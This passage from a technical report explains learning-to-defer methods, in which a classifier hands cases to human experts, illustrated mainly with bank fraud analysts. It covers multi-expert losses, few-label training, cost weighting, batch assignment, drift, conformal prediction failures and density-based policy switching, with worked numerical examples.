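*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this sum leads the classifier to make more mistakes as analysts are added, because the differences it has to learn get smaller. Suppose an application is honest with probability 0.7 and every analyst has an accuracy of 0.8. With one analyst, the target shares for "honest" and "fraud" are 0.39 and 0.17. With five analysts they are 0.14 and 0.06, and with fifty they are about 0.01 apart.

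In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs and added simulated dog experts one by one. Each expert correctly classified 85% of images of its own five breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. Every new expert covered breeds no other expert specialised in, so the best achievable accuracy could only rise. But the classifier's accuracy fell, and the whole system's fell with it.

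For each training case, their remedy, PiCCE, includes in the loss only the expert with the highest current score among those who were right. This keeps the sum small, but Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, found that raising the chosen expert's score lowers the scores of the others, even those who were also right, because all the scores share a softmax. This alone can keep an expert who starts slightly ahead in the lead, and the system may never discover a specialist who is better on rare cases.

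Montreuil and colleagues propose a decoupled loss, with a softmax for the labels and a separate sigmoid for each of the J experts:

−log p(y) − (λ / J) · Σ [ t · log u + (1 − t) · log(1 − u) ]

The sum runs over the experts. For each one, u is the estimated probability that the expert is right, t is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight of the experts' part. An expert's score depends only on that expert's record, and the label probabilities still add up to 1.

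The table shows the whole system's accuracy, in per cent, in two of their experiments. One uses simulated experts who largely know the same things, so adding more of them brings little new knowledge. The other uses human answers from CIFAR-10H.

| Training loss | 8 simulated experts | 32 simulated experts | 5 human answers | 20 human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 91.0 | 90.8 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
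| Softmax with all experts | 81.5 | 71.2 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 85.9 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 96.0 | 95.3 |
| One-vs-all | 90.1 | 88.0 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| Decoupled | 91.8 | 91.9 | 96.2 | 96.2 |

With the simulated experts, only the decoupled loss did better than using no experts. With human answers, the largest gap between any two of these L2D losses is 0.9 points. The human test is also less demanding than it looks, because "expert 3" can be a different person for each image. The system therefore can't learn each person's strengths, and learning those strengths is the main reason to model several experts.

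The decoupled loss is close to the two-model method that Mozannar and Sontag criticised. If the labels and the experts have separate networks, minimising it amounts to training a classifier and a set of models of the experts' accuracy independently. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy differed by less than 0.1 points between training these networks together and training them one after the other. Letting the two tasks share most of one network added less than half a point. Keeping the estimates of the experts' accuracy from competing with the label probabilities seems to be what matters, and a bank can do that with two ordinary models.

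### Learning from few expert labels

Most of these losses require every expert's answer to every training case. But a bank usually has only one analyst's decision for each application, and asking all five analysts to review thousands of old applications would use up the time that deferral is supposed to save.

Mozannar and Sontag used predictions to fill in missing human answers. They had human answers for 5,000 CIFAR-10H images but none for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether a person would be wrong, used it to label the 50,000, and then trained the L2D system on both sets. The system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for the two-model method, but it deferred 48% of the images instead of 21%. For many organisations, a gain of 1.2 points does not justify more than twice the human work. Probabilistic L2D, a 2025 method that Bary and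 colleagues describe, handles missing answers with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the missing answers and refitting the model. The same training can also limit each expert's workload.

Alves and colleagues avoid the gaps with a human expertise model that takes an application and an analyst's identity and predicts whether that analyst would be right. Each past decision is one training example, so only one analyst needs to have reviewed each application. Because a single model covers the whole team, a pattern that many analysts share, such as trouble with a certain type of document, can improve the estimates for an analyst with a short record.

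New analysts have almost no record to learn from. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a system in which one network converts a few of an expert's past answers into a vector describing the expert's behaviour. A second network uses this vector to predict whether the expert would be right about a new image. The system uses these predictions to create artificial expert labels for the full training set, then trains a rejector, the model that decides when to defer, on those labels. It can later adapt to an expert it has never seen by computing a new vector from a few answers. The paper reports that on CIFAR-10, with as few as 20 answers per expert, performance quickly approaches that of a system trained on all the true expert labels.

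The simulated experts are easier to assess than the bank's analysts. Each simulated expert was always right about eight of the ten classes and always wrong about the other two, so two answers per class are enough to assess them. For an analyst who is right 85% of the time, the standard error of the estimated accuracy after 20 decisions is about 8 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences a rejector has to act on.

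### Unequal error costs

When errors have different costs, the system should compare expected costs instead of error rates, as under Chow's rule. Suppose accepting a fraudster costs 1 and turning away an honest applicant costs 0.057, the main ratio in the experiments of Alves and colleagues. Say an application has a 20% probability of fraud, and analysts catch 60% of frauds of this type and accept 95% of honest applicants. The analysts are right with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.88, while a model that accepts the application is right with probability 0.80. A system that only minimizes errors would therefore defer to the analysts.

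An analyst's decision has an expected cost of about 0.082, with 0.08 from missed fraud and about 0.002 from turning away honest applicants. Automatically declining the application has an expected cost of 0.8 × 0.057 = 0.046. The bank should therefore decline it without calling an analyst.

Alves and colleagues train both the classifier and the human expertise model with each case weighted by the cost of getting it wrong. Fraud cases have a weight of 1 and honest cases a weight of 0.057. In the example, the classifier would learn a weighted fraud probability of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.057) = 0.81. The analysts' weighted probability of being right would be 0.66, so comparing p and a as usual now gives the lower-cost decision.

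A system can also be penalized for using an expert's time. Montreuil and colleagues varied the penalty for the expert with the highest one from 0 to 0.8, where an error has a penalty of 1, and coverage rose from 77% to 94%. Liu and colleagues recount that with the older softmax and one-vs-all losses, such a penalty can damage the classifier because it adds a term that flattens the label probabilities, even when there is only one expert.

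### Assigning a limited number of review slots

A price discourages deferral on average, but it can't guarantee that an analyst with eight slots gets at most eight applications today. Alves and colleagues therefore assign a whole batch at once. For every application i and every possible decision-maker j, they estimate the probability P(i, j) that the decision would be right. The variable A(i, j) is 1 if j decides application i and 0 otherwise. The system then chooses the assignment that

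- maximises the sum of P(i, j) · A(i, j) over all applications and decision-makers,
- gives each application exactly one decision-maker, and
- gives each analyst the number of applications that analyst can handle, or at most that number.

Suppose applications A, B and C arrive together, all errors cost the same, and one analyst has one free slot.

| Application | Model right | Analyst right | Gain from deferring | Expected correct decisions if this one goes to the analyst |
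|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.60 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.30 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 | 0.70 + 0.97 + 0.80 = 2.47 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.92 | +0.12 | 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.92 = 2.52 |

With no deferral, the expected number is 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.80 = 2.40, so the analyst should review C. A confidence-based policy would choose A, where the model is least certain, and do worse than leaving the slot empty. A policy that chooses the application the analyst is most likely to get right would pick B. A system that decides applications as they arrive would also use the slot on B, since deferring B is an improvement and C hasn't arrived yet.

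With one analyst, ranking applications by gain is enough. With several, choosing the best analyst for each application in turn can miss the highest total gain. Suppose analyst 1 would add 0.12 on one application and 0.10 on another, analyst 2 would add 0.11 and 0.01 on the same two, and each can take only one. Giving analyst 1 the first application leaves analyst 2 with a gain of 0.01, for a total of 0.13. Swapping them gives 0.11 + 0.10 = 0.21. Larger batches need a solver. Alves and colleagues used a constraint-programming solver and found that running it for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

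Costs also affect which application should get the slot. If an error on B costs twice as much as one on C, deferring B saves 0.14 and deferring C saves 0.12, so B should go to the analyst. The cost weighting in training gives the right choice between the model and an analyst for a single application, but the published method then adds up the weighted probabilities as if every application had the same amount at stake. To minimise total cost, the bank should also multiply each application's probabilities by its average cost weight, which is higher for applications that are more likely to be fraudulent.

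Alves and colleagues tested their method on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated analysts. They ran 25 variations of each combination of two alert rates and three ratios of false-alarm cost to missed-fraud cost. At the main cost ratio and the lower alert rate, with the cost of one missed fraud set to 1, their method's errors cost 3.40 per 100 alerts, compared with 3.63 for a one-vs-all system, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone. Their method was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, which had the lowest false-alarm cost and the lower alert rate, it did no better than random assignment. At that cost ratio, the models of analyst accuracy ranked cases worse than chance.

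The one-vs-all system had a separate accuracy model for each analyst and passed an alert to the next-best analyst when the preferred one had reached capacity. The proposed system used a shared accuracy model and a solver instead, so its gain could come from either change or both. In the test, the classifier and each analyst received about a tenth of the alerts, so humans decided about nine in ten, whereas the bank in this example can have humans review only two in ten.

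Assigning cases optimally can also mislead the bank about how good its analysts are. If the best analyst gets the hardest applications, their error rate may rise above that of weaker colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new training data.

### Adding deferral to a finished model

Many organisations can't retrain the classifier, because it is too large or comes from a supplier. Post-hoc L2D leaves the classifier as it is and trains only the rejector. The optimal rule hardly changes. The system defers when the fixed model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c.

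*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) describes an indirect way to learn this comparison. The method starts with a hypothetical reweighting of the data that makes cases the model handles well more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original data. Each case's weight is then proportional to e^(−loss/γ), where the loss is the model's expected loss and γ controls the strength of the reweighting. The method does the same for the expert and divides the model's weight by the expert's. The system defers when this density ratio is at or below a threshold τ.

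For application A, the model's expected loss is 0.30 and the analyst's is 0.40. With γ = 0.1 and leaving out constants that are the same for every case, the ratio is e^((0.40 − 0.30)/0.1) ≈ 2.7. For application B, the expected losses are 0.10 and 0.03, so the ratio is e^((0.03 − 0.10)/0.1) ≈ 0.5. A threshold of 1 leaves A to the model and sends B to the analyst, as the optimal rule does. The expected losses are unknown in practice, so the researchers train a scorer to distinguish the model's reweighted data from the expert's and calculate the ratio from its output.

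A second version of the method reweights pairs of cases and labels, giving more weight to labels the expert tends to get right, so that it defers ambiguous cases mainly when the ambiguity favours the expert. In the experiments, the density-ratio losses were competitive with common alternatives and more robust to various kinds of data corruption.

The method also kept its performance when the researchers changed the deferral rate without retraining. If two of the bank's five analysts are ill and capacity falls from 40 applications to 24, the bank can lower the threshold τ until only 24 qualify for review. The threshold controls only the total, so the bank would still need a step to assign applications to the remaining analysts.

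## Why do deferral policies fail when conditions change?

When analysts are absent, the bank knows and can adjust a threshold. Other changes are harder to notice because they make a policy's estimates wrong while the policy keeps running as before. The estimates of the model's chance of being right, p, and the analyst's, a, come from past cases. The fixed deferral cost d in Chow's rule also depends on past cases if it includes the analysts' average error rate.

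*Time to Retrain?* (2024) uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs and "concept drift" for a change in the correct answers to the same inputs. In a system that defers to a human, the human can change as well.

| What changes | What goes wrong in rejection learning | What goes wrong in L2D | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications are unlike the training data | p | p and a | A low density score, or disagreement within an ensemble |
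| Applications look familiar, but the correct answers differ | p | p and a | The true outcomes of recent cases |
| Analysts become more or less accurate | d | a | Analysts' recent results, including on cases with known answers |

### Unfamiliar applications

Suppose the model's confidence on an application from the partner's app is 0.92, and the L2D system estimates that an analyst would be right with probability 0.85. The true probabilities of being right are 0.60 for the model and 0.80 for the analyst. L2D still leaves the application to the model because 0.92 is higher than 0.85, and rejection learning with a threshold of 0.9 does the same because 0.92 is above the threshold. A density score would flag the application regardless of the model's confidence.

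Pearson and colleagues point out that in L2D, the models that predict analysts' accuracy are often trained on only part of the data, because analysts have reviewed only some of the cases. An application can therefore resemble the classifier's training data but not the cases used to train the accuracy models. A density score fitted to the classifier's training data would not detect this.

### A fraud scheme that looks ordinary

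Fraudsters change their methods in response to detection, as Leitão and colleagues note, so a new scheme may well imitate the applications that the bank accepts. Suppose 20 of the 200 applications flagged on a normal day come from salaried applicants with a stable address and a common type of document, and two of the 20 are fraudulent. The model gives each of the 20 a 0.9 probability of being honest, accepts them all and is right about 18.

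A fraud ring then copies this profile and submits ten more applications a day. Now 12 of the 30 daily applications are fraudulent and the model is right only 60% of the time, but its confidence is still 0.9. The density score is high because the training data contain thousands of such applications, and the networks in an ensemble still agree. Rejection learning with a threshold of 0.85 leaves all 30 to the model, as does L2D if it estimates the analysts' accuracy at 0.80. If analysts who phone employers really are 80% accurate, they would get 24 of the 30 right, compared with the model's 18. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) lists this kind of change among the ways confidence-based deferral can fail even when the next decision-maker is an expert.

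The bank could also monitor the daily mix of applications. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share). The profile's share has risen from 10% to about 14%, which gives a PSI of 0.017. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) mentions 0.2 as a common alarm threshold. A threshold low enough to catch the ring would also trigger an alarm when an advertisement attracted ten more honest applicants with this profile. And if ten of the profile's usual honest applicants stayed away, the mix would be the same as before, even though 12 of the 20 applicants with the profile would now be fraudulent.

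Without labels, a detector can find a change in the correct answers only if the inputs change too, according to *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025). Solozobov demonstrated this on 1.37 million loans from an online lender. Artificial changes to the loans' features raised the population stability index (PSI) by up to 1.84. Changing only the labels had no effect on any of the four monitors, which tracked features, scores, entropy and confidence. This was certain in advance, because the monitors used only the inputs and the model's outputs, which the labels don't affect. Adding more monitors of the same kind would therefore not help.

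The true outcomes would reveal the scheme, but they arrive late. Solozobov gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Even with the shortest delay, the bank would accept 300 of the ring's extra applications before learning the outcome of the first. Neither deferral policy would send analysts any applications with this profile, but analysts might notice the scheme sooner if they reviewed a random sample of accepted applications.

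Once labels arrive, the bank can work out what kind of change occurred. *WATCH* (2025) describes a monitoring method with one test for a change in the inputs and another for harm to the predictions. If both tests raise an alarm, the likely cause is unfamiliar inputs. If only the second does, the correct answers have probably changed.

### Analysts whose accuracy changes

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also reports that accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session for only nine of the 2,571 annotators in the CIFAR-10H image data, and chance would produce some falls of this size.

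An 11-point fall in an analyst's accuracy would change who should decide in many L2D cases. If the model is right about an application with probability 0.90 and the analyst with probability 0.97, the analyst should decide. If the analyst's probability falls to 0.86, the model should decide, but an L2D system trained on the analyst's average record would keep deferring to the analyst.

Rejection learning has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If the analysts' error rate rises from 6% to 16%, d should rise from 0.10 to 0.20 and the confidence threshold should fall from 0.9 to 0.8. Until someone updates the threshold, the bank will send an analyst applications on which the model's confidence is 0.85. Each has an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.15 if the bank used the model's prediction.

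The system can observe an analyst's accuracy only on deferred cases, and only after someone verifies the decisions. Fraud outcomes take at least a month to arrive, so they can't reveal within hours that an analyst is tired. Mixing in old cases with known answers gives a faster signal. These cases also help distinguish a change in the analysts from a change in the applications. If analysts do worse on new applications but as well as ever on the old ones, the applications have probably changed.

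### Why the conformal guarantee lapses

Conformal prediction's guarantee holds even for a poor model, but it requires the score of a new application's true label to be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. If the application comes from a different population, high ranks can be more likely than low ones. The bank's threshold doesn't adjust for this, because it depends only on the calibration scores.

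Suppose the sets missed the true label for 20 of 200 applications, or 10%, before the fraud ring appeared. The sets for the copied profile contain only "honest", so each of the ring's ten extra applications adds a miss. The sets now miss 30 of 210, or 14%. They look the same as before, and a policy that defers only when a set has several labels leaves all the ring's applications to the model.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) prove a limit on this loss in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The limit depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to any event. For independent cases, the guarantee falls by at most about twice the average distance between the calibration cases and the new case. In the example, fraudulent applications with the ordinary profile have risen from 1% to 5.7% of the total, a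 distance of about 0.047. The sets should therefore contain the true label at least 81% of the time, and they do so 86% of the time. However, the bank couldn't calculate this distance without labels.

Barber and colleagues also propose giving recent calibration cases more weight. On Australian electricity data, standard conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to it. This would help the bank little in the first weeks of a new scheme, because its most recent labelled cases would all predate the scheme.

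A change in how common each label is can also break the guarantee. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested models on tissue images that may show tumours. The guarantee failed on images from two clinics that had supplied no training data. It also failed on images from the original clinics when the researchers changed only the proportions of the two labels. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

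The size of the loss is hard to predict. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from the first months of COVID-19, and tested them on later data. The prediction sets were again meant to contain the true label 90% of the time, but the actual share ranged from 12% to nearly 100%. Three standard shift detectors found a change in all eight tasks, but the rank correlation between their readings and the size of the loss was at most 0.19.

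In the worst of Lee's tasks, the sets became smaller as the errors increased, so a policy that defers when a set has several labels would defer fewer cases just as the model got worse. In two of these tasks, the model relied most on a document number, and only about 2% of those numbers appeared in both the training and the test data. A method that adjusts the sets as outcomes arrive recovered much of the loss. But in one task its sets then contained at least 74% of the 459 possible labels, so a bank using them would have to defer almost everything.

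Exchangeability can also fail without doing harm. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) constructs an example in which the average input moves from 0 to 20 and the average outcome from 0 to 10, while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. The conformal predictions are as reliable as before, and a test based on their ranks does not detect the shift. A policy that deferred on low density would send nearly every new case to people unnecessarily. However, the predictor in this example is given the true relation, which a trained model might get wrong so far from its training data.

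### A test on eye images

Most of these failures concern one estimate at a time. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared whole deferral methods. They split 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing.

One of the two learned methods was a single network with an extra output for deferring. The other had two stages: an ensemble passed its predictions and measures of its uncertainty to a small network, which chose a label or deferred. The five uncertainty methods deferred when uncertainty exceeded a threshold. They were softmax, a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and a Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight and draws from it.

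The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on glaucoma images and accuracy on healthy ones, for the images each method kept. If a method defers the images it would get wrong, this figure should rise with the deferral rate. On ordinary test images, it rose for softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network but fell steadily for Monte Carlo dropout. For both learned methods, it rose at first and then fell, from a deferral rate of about 15% for one and about 40% for the other.

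The two-stage method had learned the shortcut of deferring mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Balanced accuracy on the remaining images fell, which suggests that it was deferring glaucoma it could recognise and keeping glaucoma it had missed. This would be a problem even for a screening programme that wants a doctor to see every suspected case.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added five levels of blur and five of noise to the test images. Blur made little difference to most methods. With moderate noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more. The two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate, so it was deferring images it would have classified correctly. With the single-network method, changing the cost setting to encourage deferral sometimes reduced it. The uncertainty methods were also hard to control because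 their estimates clustered near zero, so a small change in the threshold could make them defer every image. The Bayesian network's estimates were so small that the researchers considered its threshold impractical to set.

Finally, they tested images from a device not used for any of the training data. The table shows the results without deferral, as percentages. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

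| Method | Balanced accuracy, original test images | Balanced accuracy, new device | Glaucoma cases found, new device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 73.5 | 44.4 | 4.2 |
| Ensemble | 73.5 | 50.8 | 4.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 76.6 | 55.2 | 29.2 |
| SWAG | 76.6 | 46.1 | 70.8 |
| Bayesian network | 67.4 | 54.1 | 16.7 |
| Learned, single network | 74.6 | 54.8 | 58.3 |
| Learned, two stages | 71.1 | 49.6 | 0.0 |

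SWAG found most of the glaucoma but correctly cleared only 21% of healthy eyes. Every model failed on these images, so Wundram and Baumgartner didn't test deferral on them. Yet a hospital most needs deferral to work when its models fail. A good policy would have flagged the images as unfamiliar and sent nearly all of them to a doctor. Balanced accuracy on the images a method keeps doesn't measure whether a policy does this.

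The study gives some support to deferring based on uncertainty when inputs are mildly unfamiliar, though only SWAG both did well throughout the deferral tests and had a usable threshold. It doesn't cover cases where the correct answer changes, since noise doesn't alter whether an eye has glaucoma. The test set contained only about 300 glaucoma images, so balanced accuracy at high deferral rates may depend on very few of them. The learned methods needed a newly trained model for each deferral rate, while the uncertainty methods needed only a different threshold, so retraining may explain some of the learned methods' erratic behaviour.

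A larger problem is that neither learned method modelled a human. The loss for the two-stage method's second network is

−log q(y) − β · log q(defer)

This is Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss with a constant β replacing the term that indicates whether the expert was right. At the optimum, deferring gets a share of β / (1 + β) and the most probable label gets p / (1 + β), where p is that label's probability. The system therefore defers when p is below β, which is Chow's rule. The single-network method also uses a fixed penalty for deferring and no information about anyone's answers.

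All seven methods are forms of rejection learning, as this report uses the term. The study leaves deferred images out of its calculation, so the results don't depend on whether a doctor would have judged those images correctly. The study therefore can't show whether L2D's main advantage, identifying cases where the human does better, survives a change in conditions. Testing this requires modelled experts, as in the fraud experiments of Pearson and colleagues, where the better policy depends on how far the data have shifted.

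## How can uncertainty select the deferral policy?

If the better policy depends on how far the data have shifted, a system needs a way to determine when to switch. Pearson and colleagues propose "uncertainty-driven policy switching", in which an estimate of epistemic uncertainty guides the choice. The fraud-detection company Feedzai backed the research.

L2D compares the model with the analysts, which is useful only when the estimates behind the comparison are sound. In Pearson's thesis, L2D is therefore used only for familiar cases, and unfamiliar ones go straight to people.

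*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) makes a related argument about models that can only abstain. It criticises traditional reject options for considering only aleatoric uncertainty, which is reasonable only when there is so much training data that epistemic uncertainty is negligible. The paper's predictor abstains where training data are too sparse. A system that switches policies must also decide who takes the case.

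### Are humans better at novel cases?

Sending unfamiliar cases to people improves accuracy only if people do better on them than the model would. Pearson's thesis gives several reasons to expect people to do better. People can use information that isn't in the training data, reason about causes and learn as they go. An analyst who has never seen a certain identity document can look up what it should contain or call the authority that issued it.

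Suppose the model would get 60 of 100 applications from the partner's app right, but L2D overestimates the model's accuracy and defers none of them. If analysts would get 80 right, sending them all 100 gains 20 correct decisions. If the new documents confuse the analysts too and they get only 50 right, sending them the applications loses 10 correct decisions and uses 100 review slots. The bank can't tell in advance which will happen because it has no record of its analysts' work on such applications.

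Some evidence from medicine supports the assumption. In the ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues, it was best for doctors to assess a larger share of patients in hospitals that had supplied no training data. But doctors train on a wide range of patients, so a hospital that is new to the model isn't necessarily unusual to them. A new fraud scheme is a harder test of the assumption because it is unfamiliar to people too.

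The thesis also gives a reason for deferring to people that doesn't depend on accuracy. Some organisations prefer, or are legally required, to have a person review unusual cases so that someone can explain the decision and answer for it. A bank in this position might send unfamiliar applications to analysts even if the analysts were no more accurate than the model.

### A hard switch

A hard switch uses a threshold to choose between L2D and rejection learning. Pearson's version uses Hechtlinger and colleagues' form of conformal prediction, which scores a case by its density among past cases with a given label.

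The bank splits its past applications into a training part and a calibration part. It uses the training part to estimate one density for honest applications and another for fraudulent ones. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small bell curve on each past application and averaging the heights of the curves at the new application's position. Because distances between raw forms with dozens of fields mean little, Pearson's fraud system first passes each application through a neural network trained to recognise fraud and uses the values in the network's last hidden layer as the position.

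Let k(x | y) be the estimated density at x for label y, and let α be the tolerated miss rate. The threshold for each label is

T(y) = the largest t for which at least a share 1 − α of the calibration cases with label y have k(x | y) ≥ t

The prediction set for a new case contains every label whose density reaches its threshold:

C(x) = { y : k(x | y) ≥ T(y) }

The switch depends only on whether this set is empty:

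f(x) = 0 if C(x) is empty, and f(x) = 1 otherwise

When f(x) = 0, the system applies rejection learning and a human decides. When f(x) = 1, it applies L2D, which may choose either the model or a human.

Suppose the calibration part has 400 honest and 50 fraudulent applications, and α is 10%. At least 360 of the honest applications must have densities at or above the honest threshold, so that threshold is the 41st smallest of their densities. By the same rule, the fraudulent threshold is the 6th smallest density among the fraudulent applications. Say the thresholds are 0.020 and 0.008. The table shows an ambiguous application from the bank's website and one from the partner's app.

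| | Website application | Partner's app application |
|---|---|---|
| Density among honest cases (threshold 0.020) | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Density among fraud cases (threshold 0.008) | 0.045 | 0.001 |
| Prediction set | Honest, fraud | Empty |
| Policy | L2D | Rejection learning |
| Model's estimated chance of being right | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Best analyst's estimated chance of being right | 0.58 | 0.85 |
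| Who decides | Model | Analyst |

The website application resembles both honest and fraudulent ones, so L2D compares 0.62 with 0.58 and assigns the decision to the model. The application from the app resembles neither group, so its set is empty and the system skips the L2D comparison. L2D would also have assigned this decision to the model, because 0.95 is more than 0.85.

Bary and colleagues' policy would send both applications to a human, because neither set has exactly one label. Pearson's switch would stop using L2D only for novel applications. An analyst may be able to resolve an ambiguous application by finding out more, and L2D can estimate whether that review is worthwhile because it has data on how often analysts succeed with familiar applications.

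The method only needs to rank densities correctly. If every estimate were ten times too high, the thresholds would be too, and the sets would stay the same. This helps because densities are very difficult to estimate accurately with many features. Using a separate density for each label also matters, since only about 12% of the flagged applications in Pearson's data were fraudulent. With a single density for all applications, an ordinary kind of fraud could look unfamiliar just because fraud is less common.

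The value of α limits how many familiar applications the switch sends to people. A familiar application falls below the threshold for its own label about 10% of the time, and the set is empty only if it also falls below the other label's threshold. Of 200 familiar applications a day, the switch would send at most about 20 to analysts on average, which is half of the bank's 40 review slots. The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning the miss rate approaches α as the number of calibration cases for each label grows. With 50 fraudulent calibration cases, the fraud threshold depends on a few unusual applications and could easily be too high or too low.

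No choice of α guarantees that the switch will catch a given share of unfamiliar cases. With α at 1%, the threshold for "honest" might fall to 0.002. The application from the partner's app has a density of 0.003, so its set would then contain "honest", and L2D would leave it to the model. The switch also can't catch the fraud ring that copies an ordinary profile.

After choosing rejection learning, the system must pick an analyst. The thesis suggests the available analyst with the highest average accuracy on past cases, but also mentions choosing at random or comparing analysts' results on the most similar past applications. The last option is questionable because when the set is empty, even the most similar past applications may not be very similar. The system also can't follow the rule for every case if, for example, 60 applications in a day have empty sets and analysts can review only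 40. Pearson's full system therefore chooses α for each batch together with the assignments.

### Density-softmax

A system can also keep the L2D comparison and gradually change its inputs as a case becomes less familiar, rather than switch policies. This approach builds on *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023), a method for image classifiers that multiplies the network's raw scores by a density score between 0 and 1 before applying the softmax. A density score near 1 leaves the probabilities almost unchanged, and one near 0 makes all labels almost equally likely.

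Bui and Liu justify the equal probabilities with a worst-case argument. Suppose the bank knows nothing about a new kind of application and scores forecasts by squared error. If the model gives a 0.95 probability of honesty and the application is fraudulent, the error is 0.95² ≈ 0.90. A forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whether the application is honest or fraudulent, and no other forecast has a lower worst-case error. The 0.5 is a cautious choice rather than an estimate of the model's accuracy. Even if the model were right about 90% of applications from the partner's app, density-softmax would still give them probabilities near 0.5.

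### Measuring the density

Bui and Liu estimate the density with a normalizing flow, a network that converts complicated data into a simple bell-shaped distribution through reversible steps. The density of x follows from the density of the converted value z(x) and from how much the conversion stretches or squeezes the space around x:

log density(x) = log bell-curve density(z(x)) + log |det Dz(x)|

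Dz(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the conversion, and its determinant, det, measures the stretching. For a single feature with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the conversion subtracts 10 and divides by 2, so it halves all distances and the determinant is 0.5. At x = 10, the density is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. At x = 16, which converts to 3, the density is 0.0044 × 0.5 = 0.0022.

With many features, computing the determinant could take a long time. Pearson's thesis uses a flow called RealNVP, which changes only some of the features at each step and calculates the change from the features it leaves unchanged. This makes the matrix of derivatives triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. The next step changes the other features.

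The original method trains the network in three stages. Engineers first train it as a classifier, with a penalty that discourages small changes in the input from causing large changes in its internal features. They then freeze those features and fit the flow to them. Finally, they retrain the last layer with the density included, so that it can compensate for densities below 1 on familiar cases. The system needs only one pass through the network for each case. It was competitive with deep ensembles in tests on altered versions of standard image datasets, but those tests had no human to whom the classifier could defer.

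The way densities are converted into scores between 0 and 1 can change who decides. Pearson's thesis divides each log density by the largest one from training, then exponentiates and rescales the results. Suppose the largest log density is 10 and a new application has a log density of 5. The application's density is e^(5 − 10) ≈ 0.007 times the maximum. But if the rescaling divides by the largest result, the application's score is e^0.5 / e^1 ≈ 0.61, so it looks moderately familiar instead of extremely unusual.

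### Adding the analysts

For L2D, Pearson's thesis applies this idea to the one-vs-all method, which *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) extended to several experts. Because the method has separate predictors, each can have its own density model. An analyst's density model uses only the cases that analyst has reviewed.

The formulas use log-odds, also called logits. A probability p has a logit of ln(p / (1 − p)), and the sigmoid function σ turns a logit back into a probability. Let s be the density score and g the model's logit for its chosen answer. Let e be the logit of the analyst's estimated chance of being right, and let b be the logit of the analyst's average accuracy on past cases. The adjusted estimates are

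model = σ(s · g)

analyst = σ(s · e + (1 − s) · b)

As s falls to 0, the model's estimate moves to 0.5, while the analyst's moves to their average accuracy.

For example, the model's logit for an application might be 3 and the analyst's 2, while the analyst's average accuracy is 0.8, which has a logit of about 1.39. Without an adjustment, the model's probability of being right is 0.95 and the analyst's is 0.88, so the model decides. With a density score of 0.1, the model's logit shrinks to 0.3 and its probability to 0.57. The analyst's logit becomes 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1.39 ≈ 1.45, for a probability of 0.81, so the analyst decides. The table shows how the estimates change with the density score, assuming the score is the same for both.

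| Density score | Model | Analyst | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.88 | Model |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.87 | Model |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.84 | Analyst |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | Analyst |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | Analyst |

The decision changes at a score of about 0.58, so an application with the score of 0.61 from the rescaling example would stay with the model, and one with a score of 0.007 would go to the analyst.

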